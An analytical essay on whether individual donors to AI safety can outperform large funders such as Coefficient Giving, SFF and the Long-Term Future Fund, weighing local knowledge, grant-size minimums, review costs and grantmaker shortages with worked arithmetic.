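# Local knowledge and small grants as a role for individual donors in AI safety

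## The argument and the funders it is measured against

AI safety is research, policy work and training aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Philanthropy funds much of it, and most of that money comes from a handful of funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists well over $500 million of giving in 2025, more than 70 percent of it from a single foundation. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. These totals are rough because many of the entries are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another.

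An individual donor can look superfluous next to sums like these, which raises the question of what their $5,000 adds. Here, the term means someone who gives their own money, usually between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and has no staff to vet grants.

One answer is that individuals do better than large funders where they know people and projects that the funders do not, or where a grant is too small to justify a foundation's cost of reviewing it. The strong form of this answer is that individuals should expect to do better only in these cases.

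### The funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research instead of waiting for applications.

The next largest funder is Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. Its *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million of that to 18 organisations. Longview shares the fund's report with people who may give more than $100,000, and in *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* it offers grant recommendations to those who give more than $1 million a year. Longview is not wholly independent of the bigger foundation, Open Philanthropy, whose grant record for *Longview Philanthropy*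 includes almost $16 million of general support in October 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which a panel of evaluators advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on where to give. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million for that year, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Rounds are slow. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, groups that applied to the main round by April could expect a recommendation in September and full payment by the end of the year, though most would receive a smaller advance early on. Non-profit applicants need charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts donations on behalf of a person or project without that status and passes them on.

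Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a platform where every grant is public and money can arrive within days. It gives budgets to regrantors, people who grant other donors' money on their own judgement. Its grants are much smaller than those of the big foundations, according to the bulletin's figures (the mean grant is the total divided by the number of grants).

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Mean grant | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
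|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | about $1.8M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview | $60M | not listed | – | $350M | 13 |
| SFF | $35M | 89 | about $390,000 | $30M | 8 |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | about $26,000 | $6M | 1 |

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that gave mainly to individuals and small projects, funded small requests for many years. Its parent, EA Funds, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, for just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The fund closed in 2026, and its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. One that is directly relevant to individual donors is that some of the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals, to companies and to work near policy, took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that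 housed the fund.

Two successors have taken over much of this work. EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million for grants typically below $150,000. Lightcone Commons, started by the LTFF manager Oliver Habryka, planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and accepts individuals without charitable status. Anyone who claims in 2026 that institutions overlook small projects has to account for both funds.

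### The baseline

The right comparison for an individual's gift is with a large funder's last dollar. Suppose a foundation ranks every grant it could make by the good done per dollar, and funds them from the top of the list until the year's budget runs out. The last grant it funds sets its funding bar. A donor learns very little from finding that a gift is worse than the foundation's best grant, since that grant is already funded. The donor needs to know whether the gift would do more good per dollar than the grant at the bar.

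A donor can match the good done by a large foundation's last dollars with almost no work, by giving to a group the foundation already funds. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued this in 2021 with the example of a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. If the center ends up with $1,000 more than it would have had, the gift does about as much good as the final $1,000 of the foundation's grant. If the foundation instead gives $1,000 less next time, it can spend that money on something else near its bar for funding. Donors call this second outcome "funging", from "fungible".

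The reasoning fits in a line. Set the bar at 1, let *p* be the chance that the foundation cuts its own grant in response, and let *v* be the value of an extra dollar at the center. The gift is then worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *v*

per dollar. A foundation that funds the center until a further dollar there does no more good than a dollar elsewhere has pushed *v* down to about 1, and so the whole expression comes to about 1, whatever *p* is.

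Carl Shulman (2016) had reached the same floor five years earlier in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. He was consulting for Open Philanthropy at the time and writing for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. He suggested that a small donor who doubts their own judgement can give to one of the foundation's grantees and email the foundation to ask it to reduce its grant by the same amount.

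The floor depends on assumptions that may not hold. If the foundation stopped where it did because it thought the grantee had enough, *v* may be well below 1. If the donor's values differ from the foundation's, a freed dollar may go to something the donor cares little about. The foundation may also take a long time to spend that dollar. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, had about $10 billion in 2016 and was saving nearly all of it, so a freed dollar might go unspent for years. More research would then guide the spending, but the field would be more crowded. Shulman illustrated the effect of crowding with logarithmic returns, where each proportional increase in a field's budget does the same amount of good. Under that assumption, a marginal dollar does 90 percent less good once the field's budget has grown tenfold.

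On that model, growth from $550 million a year to $1.8 billion would cut the value of the marginal dollar in AI safety by more than two thirds. But donors in 2025 already expected much of the new money, and Todd pointed out that only funding beyond what people expected should lower their estimate of the returns. Still, if the marginal dollar is worth less, individual donors can more easily find grants that do better.

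### Two ways to beat it

A donor who wants to do better than 1 needs a project that is worth more than the bar and that the large funders would not have paid for anyway. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a project is worth three times the bar, and there is an even chance that a large funder would have supported it. If the funder would have, the donor's dollar only frees one of the funder's, which is worth 1. Otherwise it buys something worth 3, so the gift is worth 2 on average.

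By this calculation, a donor who duplicates a large funder loses little, because the donation is still worth the floor value. It is worse to fund a project worth less than 1, which the large funders left alone because it was weak. The two conditions are also hard to meet together, because the projects that no large funder will support include all those that experienced grantmakers examined and turned down, as well as overlooked ones. Todd warned that many organisations advertising a funding gap have already approached the large funders and received nothing. An individual therefore needs a reason to think that a particular gap is an oversight, and the argument includes two possible reasons.

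Local knowledge is what a donor knows about a person or project from direct contact that a large funder would have to spend time learning. A grantmaker can keep up only so many relationships, and in early-stage work, where a project has no track record and little or no earlier funding, the decision depends mostly on the person. A former colleague may know that someone finishes what they start, or that they will go back to a software job if they can't cover another month's rent. Todd's suggestions for gifts based on this kind of knowledge include graduate school, a career change, therapy, or a few months to try out a new non-profit. An American can give a friend money for any of these as a personal gift, which isn't tax-deductible but avoids the legal work that became a burden for the LTFF's staff.

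The case for small grants starts from the staff time and administration that a grant requires whatever its size. Longview Philanthropy, for instance, looks into a grantee's governance, confirms its registration with the regulator, asks about upcoming organisational changes, and follows up after the money arrives. This work does not shrink in proportion to the grant. A foundation short of staff will therefore tend to have a minimum grant size, written or unwritten, below which it will not consider a request. EA Funds observes that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs, and that many institutions do not make grants of that size. EA Funds was raising money for such grants when it wrote this, but its account of the institutions matches the averages in the table.

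These averages do not show the range of grants, however. SFF's recommendations for 2025 go as low as $15,950, and they include $230,000 for research led by one man, David Lorell, with a non-profit receiving the money for him. Todd conceded that the big funders consider many small grants, and claimed only that they are more likely to miss small grants than large ones.

Each half of the argument faces an objection. A donor who knows that a friend would do excellent work could tell a foundation and let it pay. Shulman raised this objection about donors' research in general. And if small grants cost too much to review, they may cost an individual no less. EA Funds makes this second objection, arguing that a fund spreads the cost of its checks and payments over hundreds of grants, while a solo donor bears nearly the full overhead on each one.

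The argument depends on both local knowledge and small grants. The foundation cannot simply take the donor's word for the friend, so it has to review the grant, and it may not bother for $5,000. The individual can skip that review only for people they already know well for other reasons. An individual assessing a stranger's $5,000 application has no advantage over a foundation and several disadvantages. The promising cases combine knowledge with small size, as a reader named Owen described in reply to Shulman's essay. People who do direct work in a field may recognise small opportunities clearly above the bar, and can fund them without taking up a larger funder's attention. Shulman agreed, so long as the opportunities are smaller than what the donor has set aside. For bigger ones, he advised pooling money with others.

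### How far its proponents go

None of these writers holds the strong form of the argument. By 2018 the arrival of large foundations had left established AI safety organisations with little room for more funding, and individuals were advised to look among small, young organisations and to think about whom a grant would bring into the field. Todd went further in 2021 and encouraged people who give between $100,000 and $2 million a year to consider acting as "angels", who find projects early so that foundations can expand them later. But he recommended a fund for donors who had little time and knew of no unusual opportunities, and he would have chosen the LTFF himself if he had to give at once.

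Mark Xu's *Four Perspectives on Small Donors in EA* lists four strategies: giving to the same organisations as the large donors, entering a donor lottery, using local knowledge, and making grants that large donors cannot make. Xu ranks grants that large donors cannot make first. His example is a $5,800 political donation, where the law limits what any one person may give, however wealthy they are. He ranks local knowledge second, but suggests using a lottery to build up a larger sum first, because he would rather see one person make $1 million in local grants than a hundred people make $10,000 worth each.

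The lottery was Shulman's main recommendation too. A donor puts in $1,000 for a one-in-a-hundred chance to direct $100,000 and does the serious research only after winning, which cuts the expected research effort per dollar by 99 percent. Shulman thought the best scale for a donor was between $100,000 and $100 million. A lottery gives anyone a chance at that scale, and small donors can already match the largest ones by covering grants those donors would otherwise make, which frees the larger donors' money for other uses (known as "funging"). He therefore concluded that small donors should expect to do at least as well at the margin as the largest. This is a stronger claim than the argument from local knowledge, and it rests on different grounds. A large foundation, he argued, has a reputation to protect across many causes, makes its grantees dependent, and has few staff hours for each dollar.

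Shulman's historical evidence is suggestive but thin. From 2012 Nick Beckstead and an anonymous private donor ran a small fund that supported work on AI risk and effective altruism years before Open Philanthropy did. Shulman cautioned that the foundation's later arrival does not prove that the earlier money did more good than the foundation's last dollar. Beckstead reported in 2016 that equally promising and neglected opportunities had become harder to find with Open Philanthropy in the field. There is no reason in the bulletin's figures to think such opportunities have become easier to find since.

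EA Funds takes nearly the opposite view from Shulman's. It argues that most individuals will achieve more by giving through a fund, because people giving alone mostly hear about organisations with a communications team, which least need more money. But it makes an exception for well-informed, well-connected donors who know the field. This exception acknowledges the value of local knowledge, even though EA Funds has a strong incentive to deny it.

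The word "only" is harder to defend. Political gifts beat the baseline because of legal limits, and a donor doesn't need to know a candidate to make one. Shulman credited much of the success he had seen among small donors to differences in values, such as giving more weight to future generations. Both he and Todd also thought it unhealthy for an organisation to depend on a single funder, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now pays to reduce that dependence. Nearly $10 million of its 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which grantees receive only if other donors give. A donor with $1,000 and no local knowledge can unlock some of that money, and can also consult SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a public list of what its evaluators would have supported with a larger budget. So the strong form of the claim is false as a general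 statement about individual donors. The claim worth testing is the weaker one, that local knowledge and small size give individuals a real advantage over the funders in the table.

### Why regrantors count as evidence

Individual donors seldom publish what they gave or how it turned out, which makes the claim hard to test. Regrantors leave better records. They spend other people's money, but they use the same personal judgement, often about people they know, and on Manifund they don't need a committee's approval. Their results need some discounting before they apply to an ordinary donor, because regrantors are chosen for their knowledge of the field and the platform handles much of the administration.

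The LTFF offers related evidence, since its managers were mostly practitioners who made grants on the side. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, they generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund. Parikh defends this arrangement, arguing that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund and so find it hard to back a promising idea that isn't yet established.

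## A fund that refused requests under $10,000

The LTFF's April 2019 grant round is a useful test of the argument from small grants, because the fund had a stated minimum grant size and one of its managers, Oliver Habryka, publicly explained what it cost to make a grant. Almost 100 people and organisations applied, and the five managers recommended funding 23 of the applications, totalling $923,150. When a reader asked why the others had failed, one reason Habryka gave was that some had requested less than the fund's $10,000 minimum.

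Most of the grants the fund did make were well above $10,000. In EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the report on the round, the 21 grants that went ahead total $875,150, with a median of $30,000. The smallest, for exactly $10,000, went to Orpheus Lummis for a period of study before a PhD in machine learning. Habryka was less sure of this grant than of any other he recommended. He had not had time to look into the reviews he had received of Lummis's work, but he accepted lighter checks because the sum was small and the grant was unlikely to do harm. In the previous round, the LTFF had also funded an event that Lummis ran. The time needed to review a grant was therefore not wholly fixed, since a manager could spend less time on a smaller one, at least when the fund had already dealt with the applicant.

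Private donors paid for the other two recommendations. Lauren Lee had asked for $20,000 to work on preventing burnout among people in effective altruism and related fields. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, found that her request did not meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope, and a donor who knew of the application then paid for it personally. Mikhail Yagudin had asked for $28,000 to give copies of a novel about rational thinking to winners of mathematics olympiads, and a donor paid before CEA had decided. In both cases, an individual acted where an institution could not or did not. But both requests were well over the minimum, and the managers had already recommended them, so neither donor found something the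 fund had missed.

### Applicants the managers had no time to vet

Local knowledge matters more for another item on Habryka's list, plans that seemed good but came from applicants he could not assess without spending far more time than he had. He thought evaluating an unknown applicant whose plan required real skill would take at least 5 more hours, and often 10, for interviews, testimonials and a closer look at the case. He expected the average grant of this kind to do more harm than good without that work.

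Habryka thought about 50 applications would survive a first sift. Spending five to ten hours on each would take 250 to 500 hours. The round lasted about a month and already took the managers about 80 hours. One reader replied that it was reasonable for two people to work full time for a month to give away nearly $1 million well. Habryka agreed that the fund should put more into vetting, but he doubted that people with good judgement in this field could take the time away from their other jobs.

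The managers therefore relied on what they and their contacts already knew. Habryka had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote up, but for most applications someone on the team shared a contact with the applicant. He also gave weight to referrals and to public writing that showed good judgement. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Habryka had emailed once, endorsed one applicant, and Habryka counted this in the applicant's favour.

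Habryka did not think more interviews would fully make up for a lack of contact. Applicants try to look competent in interviews, and he thought he learned much more from working with someone on a problem for a few hours. If he was right, a donor who has worked with an applicant has better evidence than the fund could collect in the same number of hours. Readers worried that this favoured people who lived near a grantmaker. Habryka answered that the team's members had been picked for their separate networks, and that only he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area full time. That lets a fund judge more people with little effort, but five managers still won't know many competent people.

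### What a grant cost to administer

Habryka made a separate estimate for the administration of a grant. He supposed that one person worked full time on logistics, and that management, communications and software took up half of another person's time. He assumed that each could have earned about $150,000 elsewhere, and that CEA paid each about $60,000, of which 30 percent went in tax. Counting the lost earnings and the tax, he got

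($150,000 + 0.3 × $60,000) × 1.5 = $252,000 a year.

EA Funds made fewer than 100 grants a year, so he estimated an average cost of $2,000 to $3,000 per grant. The lower end is slightly too low on his own figures, since $252,000 spread over 100 grants is already $2,520 each. He guessed that one additional grant cost about half the average, or roughly $1,000 to $2,000.

Most of the argument that followed was about the salaries. Habryka had at first counted both in full, which gives $315,000 a year. A reader objected that CEA's staff would not have donated the whole of a $150,000 salary. If they had given away a tenth of it, the cost would be

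($15,000 + $60,000) × 1.5 = $112,500 a year,

or a little over $1,100 per grant. Habryka replied that he wanted to count all the money held by people committed to effective altruism, including what they keep for themselves. On that view CEA's $60,000 only changes hands, apart from the tax, while the lost $150,000 is a real loss. The reader answered that a dollar held by a charity and a dollar in a sympathiser's pocket probably do very different amounts of good, and that selecting grants at all seems to presuppose this.

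The reader's argument is stronger. People gave to the LTFF to improve the long-term future, and that aim is not set back when its staff forgo money they might have spent on themselves in another job. Habryka also applies tax to the $60,000 but not the $150,000. If the $150,000 is a pre-tax salary, taxing both at 30 percent reduces the total to $184,500. However, neither calculation includes the other work the staff could have done for CEA, which may be worth more than their pay.

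Another reader converted the estimate into hours of work. By Habryka's figures, an hour of staff time costs about $85, assuming 2,000 working hours a year, so a marginal cost of $1,000 to $2,000 implies 12 to 24 hours of administration for each extra grant. That seemed high to the reader for exchanging bank details, moving money, accounting, auditing and correcting mistakes. It does seem high for a routine payment, but less so for a grant to an individual that needs legal advice.

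### The smallest grant worth making

One of the readers proposed that a grant's benefit should at least equal the money granted plus CEA's cost of distributing it. The arithmetic that follows extends this test to work out how large a grant must be to justify that cost. The extension is not Habryka's.

Suppose that a grant of *G* dollars does *k* times as much good per dollar as a grant at the funding bar, and that the review cost is *C*. If we measure everything in dollars spent at the bar, the grant produces *kG* and uses up *G* + *C*. It is worth making when

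*kG* ≥ *G* + *C*.

For any *k* above 1, the smallest worthwhile grant is therefore

*C* / (*k* − 1).

| Value relative to the bar (*k*) | Smallest grant if *C* = $1,000 | If *C* = $2,000 | If *C* = $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 1.2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 10 | about $110 | about $220 | about $330 |

With *C* at $2,000, the top of Habryka's range for one more grant, a $10,000 minimum is correct for projects worth 1.2 times the bar but five times too high for projects worth twice the bar. A flat $10,000 minimum makes sense only if small requests are barely better than the grants the fund could make instead. The LTFF's managers clearly did not believe this about small projects in general, since they spent their spare time looking for good ones.

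The more efficient the market for grants, the higher the floor it justifies. In an efficient market few bargains are left, so *k* is close to 1, and the smallest worthwhile grant grows without limit as *k* approaches 1. The reader who proposed the test thought an efficient market might justify a floor, but only one of about $2,000. That floor is actually right when small projects are worth twice the bar, which means the market still has plenty of bargains.

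Vetting strangers raises these minimums somewhat, because a fund pays to vet the applicants it rejects as well as those it accepts. If administering a grant costs *A*, vetting an application costs *V*, and a share *q* of vetted applications succeed, the fund's overhead is *A* + *V*/*q* per grant. With $1,500 for administration, seven and a half hours of vetting at $85 an hour, and 23 successes out of 50, overhead is about $2,900 per grant, and a $10,000 floor is right for projects worth about 1.3 times the bar. This doesn't change the conclusion much, but it would if a manager's hour were worth several times $85, as it may be where reviewers are scarcer than money.

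On these figures, a donor who already knows the applicant saves $425 to $850 of vetting at $85 an hour. That is 8.5% to 17% of a $5,000 grant, but less than 1% of a $100,000 grant.

Donors have costs too, mainly the tax deduction they lose by giving to a person instead of a charity. At a tax rate of 30 percent, a donor who gives a friend $5,000 could have given a charity about $7,140 at the same cost, so the friend's work must be worth about 1.43 times the bar to justify the gift. A fund that spends $2,000 on review needs a $5,000 grant to be worth 1.4 times the bar, which is almost the same. The personal gift is cheaper than the fund's grant only below about $4,700. Donors who would not have claimed a deduction anyway don't have this cost, so for them a gift to someone they already know is worth making at almost any size if the work is above the bar.

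### Objections to the floor

The reader mainly complained that a $5,000 grant could easily be worth $50,000 to the community, far more than the $2,000 of CEA's time needed to make it. In the notation above, *k* is 10, and the grant yields $43,000 more than the grant money and staff time combined.

This example assumes a very good project, and a fund does not know in advance which projects are very good. But they don't have to be common. Suppose a few $5,000 requests are worth ten times the bar and the rest are exactly at it. Funding them all breaks even if about one request in 22 is of the good kind. If the rest are worth nothing, the share has to be about one in seven. It would have to be higher still if some of the grants do harm, as Habryka feared of grants to people whom nobody had vetted. The objection succeeds against a rule that refuses small requests unread, but it does not show that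 a fund should approve most of them.

A floor also encourages people to ask for too much. Someone who needs $4,000 can add $6,000 of expenses and become eligible. The fund then saves nothing on administration, because it still has to process the request, and it spends $6,000 on things the applicant didn't think worth asking for. Habryka thought it made some sense that $1,000 grants are hard to get, given about $2,000 of overhead. That is a fair reason to refuse $1,000 requests, which would have to be worth three times the bar, but a weak one for refusing $8,000 requests, which would need to be worth only 1.25 times the bar.

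The list of grants contains no strong sign of padding. Only Lummis received exactly the minimum, and the next smallest grant was $17,900. But the list omits people who padded a request and were turned down, and people who saw the minimum and never applied.

The reader proposed dropping the fixed threshold and letting the managers weigh each grant's cost against its benefit. Another reader objected that estimating costs case by case would take up more of the managers' time, and that applicants outside their networks would face a higher threshold than insiders because strangers take more work to assess. The first reader replied that the managers could count the same notional $2,000 against every request, and that this would add negligible work because they already gave grants numerical ratings. The reply answers both objections convincingly, but a uniform charge doesn't reflect the extra work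 of assessing a stranger rather than a former colleague, and someone still has to do that work.

In a separate discussion, an EA Funds manager made a more general case for small grants. Small requests take less time to evaluate, so managers move only moderately fewer dollars per hour when they work on them. Much of the value of these grants comes from letting people test whether they are suited to a kind of work, which they might then do on a larger scale. The manager thought some people could instead get money from well-off friends who know their skills and plans and are willing to fund them, but that this misses many people who ought to get money. This is an important limit on what individual donors can do, since their local knowledge doesn't help a promising person who has no rich friends.

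### The minimum since 2019

EA Funds soon lowered its $10,000 minimum. *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open* (2020) announced a cut to $5,000 and invited applications from small teams and individuals who needed smaller grants than other institutions were likely to make (under about $100,000). By early 2021 the minimum had fallen to $1,000, according to *Apply to EA Funds now*. A later notice, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*, gave a range of $1,000 to $500,000 or more.

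The fund may have been a little stricter in practice than its rule. One of its managers told an enquirer that there was no minimum grant in principle, but that the charity running the fund's operations preferred to avoid grants below about $2,000 because of the overhead, though the manager was unsure of the exact number. Even so, $2,000 is a reasonable minimum if overhead is still about $2,000 and small projects are worth about twice the bar.

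The LTFF kept the $1,000 minimum in its last years. EA Funds' application page, *Get funding for your high-impact project*, still listed the LTFF and gave a grant range of $1,000 to $500,000. The fund no longer takes applications, as EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms. Its $10,000 rule ended years before it closed, so a donor who cites that rule as a present gap in funding is out of date.

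According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, about $2.8 million of the LTFF's money was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest to the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons normally charges 5 percent (3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for evaluators), though it waived both fees on the LTFF's money. A 5 percent fee brings in $250 on a $5,000 grant and reaches $2,000 only on a $40,000 grant. If a grant still costs about what Habryka estimated in 2019, larger grants have to subsidise the small ones, or someone has to cover the difference.

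The Transformative AI Fund has no stated minimum, but EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives $10,000, the old minimum, as the bottom of the fund's usual range. The new fund's full-time team should ease the shortage of time that left good plans unassessed in 2019. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with a breakdown by grant size, starting before the end of 2026. These should show how often requests for $3,000 or $5,000 succeed.

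## A foundation with more money than reviewers

In 2019 the LTFF's managers lacked the few hundred hours they needed to vet promising strangers. Coefficient Giving has the same shortage and far more money to grant. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who heads its work on AI governance and policy, described the problem in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, while recruiting for the foundation's AI teams. He expected about $1 billion of AI grants that year from Good Ventures, and more from dozens of other funders the foundation advises. He thought a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. When the foundation hires one fewer person, he wrote, that money usually stays unspent for another year.

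The foundation funds proposals that people send in, renewals of earlier grants, and new organisations that its staff initiate by spotting a gap and recruiting a founder. Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than the rest, but the foundation has moved towards it because nobody has sent in good proposals for many of the gaps it wants filled. It closed its request for proposals on AI governance in January to free staff time for this work. In September, Coefficient Giving issued *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects.

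Even so, spending has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, also from September, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. In August alone the foundation committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It did this partly by shortening its investigations and by requiring only one sign-off beyond the investigator's for a typical grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. The foundation says staff time is still the main limit on its work.

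### How real the shortage is

Most of this evidence comes from people who were recruiting, which gave them a reason to describe their vacancies as urgent. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, had less at stake because he had just left Coefficient Giving, though for another funder. He regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the funding bar get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. He estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, but he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

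Several readers of Muehlhauser's post did not believe there was a shortage. One posted the rejection email from the hiring round, which reported more than 1,500 applications. Others asked why the foundation didn't hire people slightly below its standard if the alternative was to leave millions unspent. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is scarce too. Jake Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, worried that a much lower standard could do diffuse long-term harm, but acknowledged that his team might be making the wrong trade-off. The critics may well be right about the hiring, but someone with a small project faces the same wait whether or not the foundation could have avoided the shortage.

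A more important question for donors is whether the field is short of reviewers or of good proposals. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* blamed the gaps in the field mainly on a lack of promising applications. But the official notice for the 2026 hiring round said that Coefficient Giving had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. Both can be true of different kinds of work, but only a shortage of reviewers leaves good projects unfunded for an individual with $5,000 to find.

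### The cost of a grantmaker's hour

A grantmaker who works 2,000 hours and moves $30 million to $100 million a year directs $15,000 to $50,000 an hour. The wage for the role is trivial by comparison, at about $76 to $95 an hour based on the salary of $151,800 to $189,000 listed on the jobs site Jobera. That is close to the $85 an hour that Habryka's figures implied for the LTFF.

An hour spent on a small request delays $15,000 to $50,000 in other grants. The foundation can still grant that money later, so it loses only the share of the value that the delay destroys. If that share is 10 percent, an hour of review costs $1,500 to $5,000, and a five-hour review costs $7,500 to $25,000. Spending five hours on a $5,000 request would therefore cost more than the grant itself.

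Some small grants still make sense, since some projects are worth many times the bar. By the rule applied to the LTFF, *C*/(*k* − 1), a project worth twice the bar justifies its review if it needs at least $7,500 to $25,000. A project worth 1.2 times the bar must need at least $37,500 to $125,000. The table uses the same rule to give the multiple of the bar that a grant must reach to justify five hours of review. The lower figure in each range is for $15,000 an hour and the higher for $50,000.

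| Value lost by delay | Cost of five hours | $5,000 grant | $50,000 grant | $200,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $750–$2,500 | 1.15–1.5 | 1.02–1.05 | about 1.01 |
| 3% | $2,250–$7,500 | 1.45–2.5 | 1.05–1.15 | 1.01–1.04 |
| 10% | $7,500–$25,000 | 2.5–6 | 1.15–1.5 | 1.04–1.13 |
| 30% | $22,500–$75,000 | 5.5–16 | 1.45–2.5 | 1.11–1.38 |

The assumed loss hardly matters for a $200,000 grant, which clears the bar by a modest margin in every row. But it almost entirely determines whether a $5,000 request is worth reviewing. The foundation should review such requests if the loss is 1 percent, but at 30 percent it should refuse them unread unless it has some easily obtained sign that a project is extraordinary.

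Ten percent seems too low an estimate of the value lost to a year's delay. On Shulman's logarithmic model, a dollar does 10 percent less good a year later if the field's spending has grown by about 11 percent, and half as much good if spending has doubled. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and are set to nearly triple in 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) discusses an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to roughly $40 billion a year of new giving, across all causes. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so they can do more with money that arrives now.

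However, unspent money earns a return, and a proposal that waits three months in a queue loses three months, not a year. The calculation also values every hour at the average, but a grantmaker can make time for a small request by dropping the least useful task that week.

The amount each grantmaker moves is also uncertain. According to the official hiring notice, the average is more than $10 million a year, though many move over $50 million in their first year. At $10 million a year and a 10 percent loss, a five-hour review costs only $2,500. Mendel's team had three grant investigators in 2025 and expected to grant over $140 million that year. That is about $23,000 an hour for each investigator, so the same review would cost nearly $12,000. Five hours is a guess at the length of a light review, and it leaves out administration and the time spent on proposals that fail.

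Faster investigations don't necessarily help small applicants, either. If the foundation halves the hours it spends on each grant and thereby doubles the money that each hour moves, each review still uses time that could have moved as much money to other grants as before.

A grantmaker can also respond to a small request by making it bigger. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel talked to him a few times, urged him to plan bigger, and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving software correct, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A donor with $10,000 could have paid for the experiment, but not for the company. Enlarging a good request makes sense for a grantmaker whose time is this scarce, but it doesn't help a project that really needs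 only $10,000.

### Why trusted organisations still have gaps

If money loses value quickly while it waits to be granted, the foundation could send more of it to organisations it already trusts, with almost no review. Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates applications for SFF, pressed Muehlhauser on this in the comments. He named five organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million, among them METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and MATS, which trains new researchers. SFF hires people like him for a month or two, and they direct millions to such organisations because they seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, SFF does more harm than good and should stop.

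Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation the foundation rates highly can still have a funding gap, and they have very different implications for a donor.

- The organisation may be trying to diversify its funders, and money from anyone else is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving. A gift from any independent donor helps here, with or without local knowledge.
- It may have good uses for more money that nonetheless fall below the foundation's bar. A donor who fills this gap does worse than the baseline, unless the foundation has misjudged the work.
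- It may have acquired room for more funding since its last grant. The foundation says it cannot afford to investigate new claims of this kind from every grantee every few months.
- It may be in the queue for a renewal or an expansion that nobody has time to look into soon.

Local knowledge should be most valuable for judging whether an organisation needs money, because foundation staff cannot recheck this every few months. A person who works alongside an organisation may know that it has found a strong candidate but cannot offer a salary, months before a grantmaker next reviews it. A gift to an organisation already waiting for the foundation's review is less risky but has a smaller potential benefit. The money arrives sooner, and the donor loses little if the foundation later gives less as a result.

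All four cases look the same to an outsider, who sees only a respected organisation asking for money. A donor can ask the organisation when Coefficient Giving last reviewed it and whether it has already asked the foundation for this sum. The organisation has some reason to describe a refusal as a delay, but a donor who knows the staff well is more likely to hear which it was. One reader suggested that the foundation tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant, which would probably do more good than enquiries from any number of individual donors.

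Muehlhauser's reply explains the gaps convincingly, but it is less convincing as a defence of holding money back. Two of his four reasons are essentially that the foundation hasn't had time to look, and Alexander's point was that a quick look might be enough. On the dilemma about SFF, Muehlhauser answered that he knew things about some of its grantees that made him pessimistic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same grants. SFF could therefore be doing good on the whole while making some grants that a better-informed funder would refuse. He also expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and the search for founders, which a quick look cannot replace.

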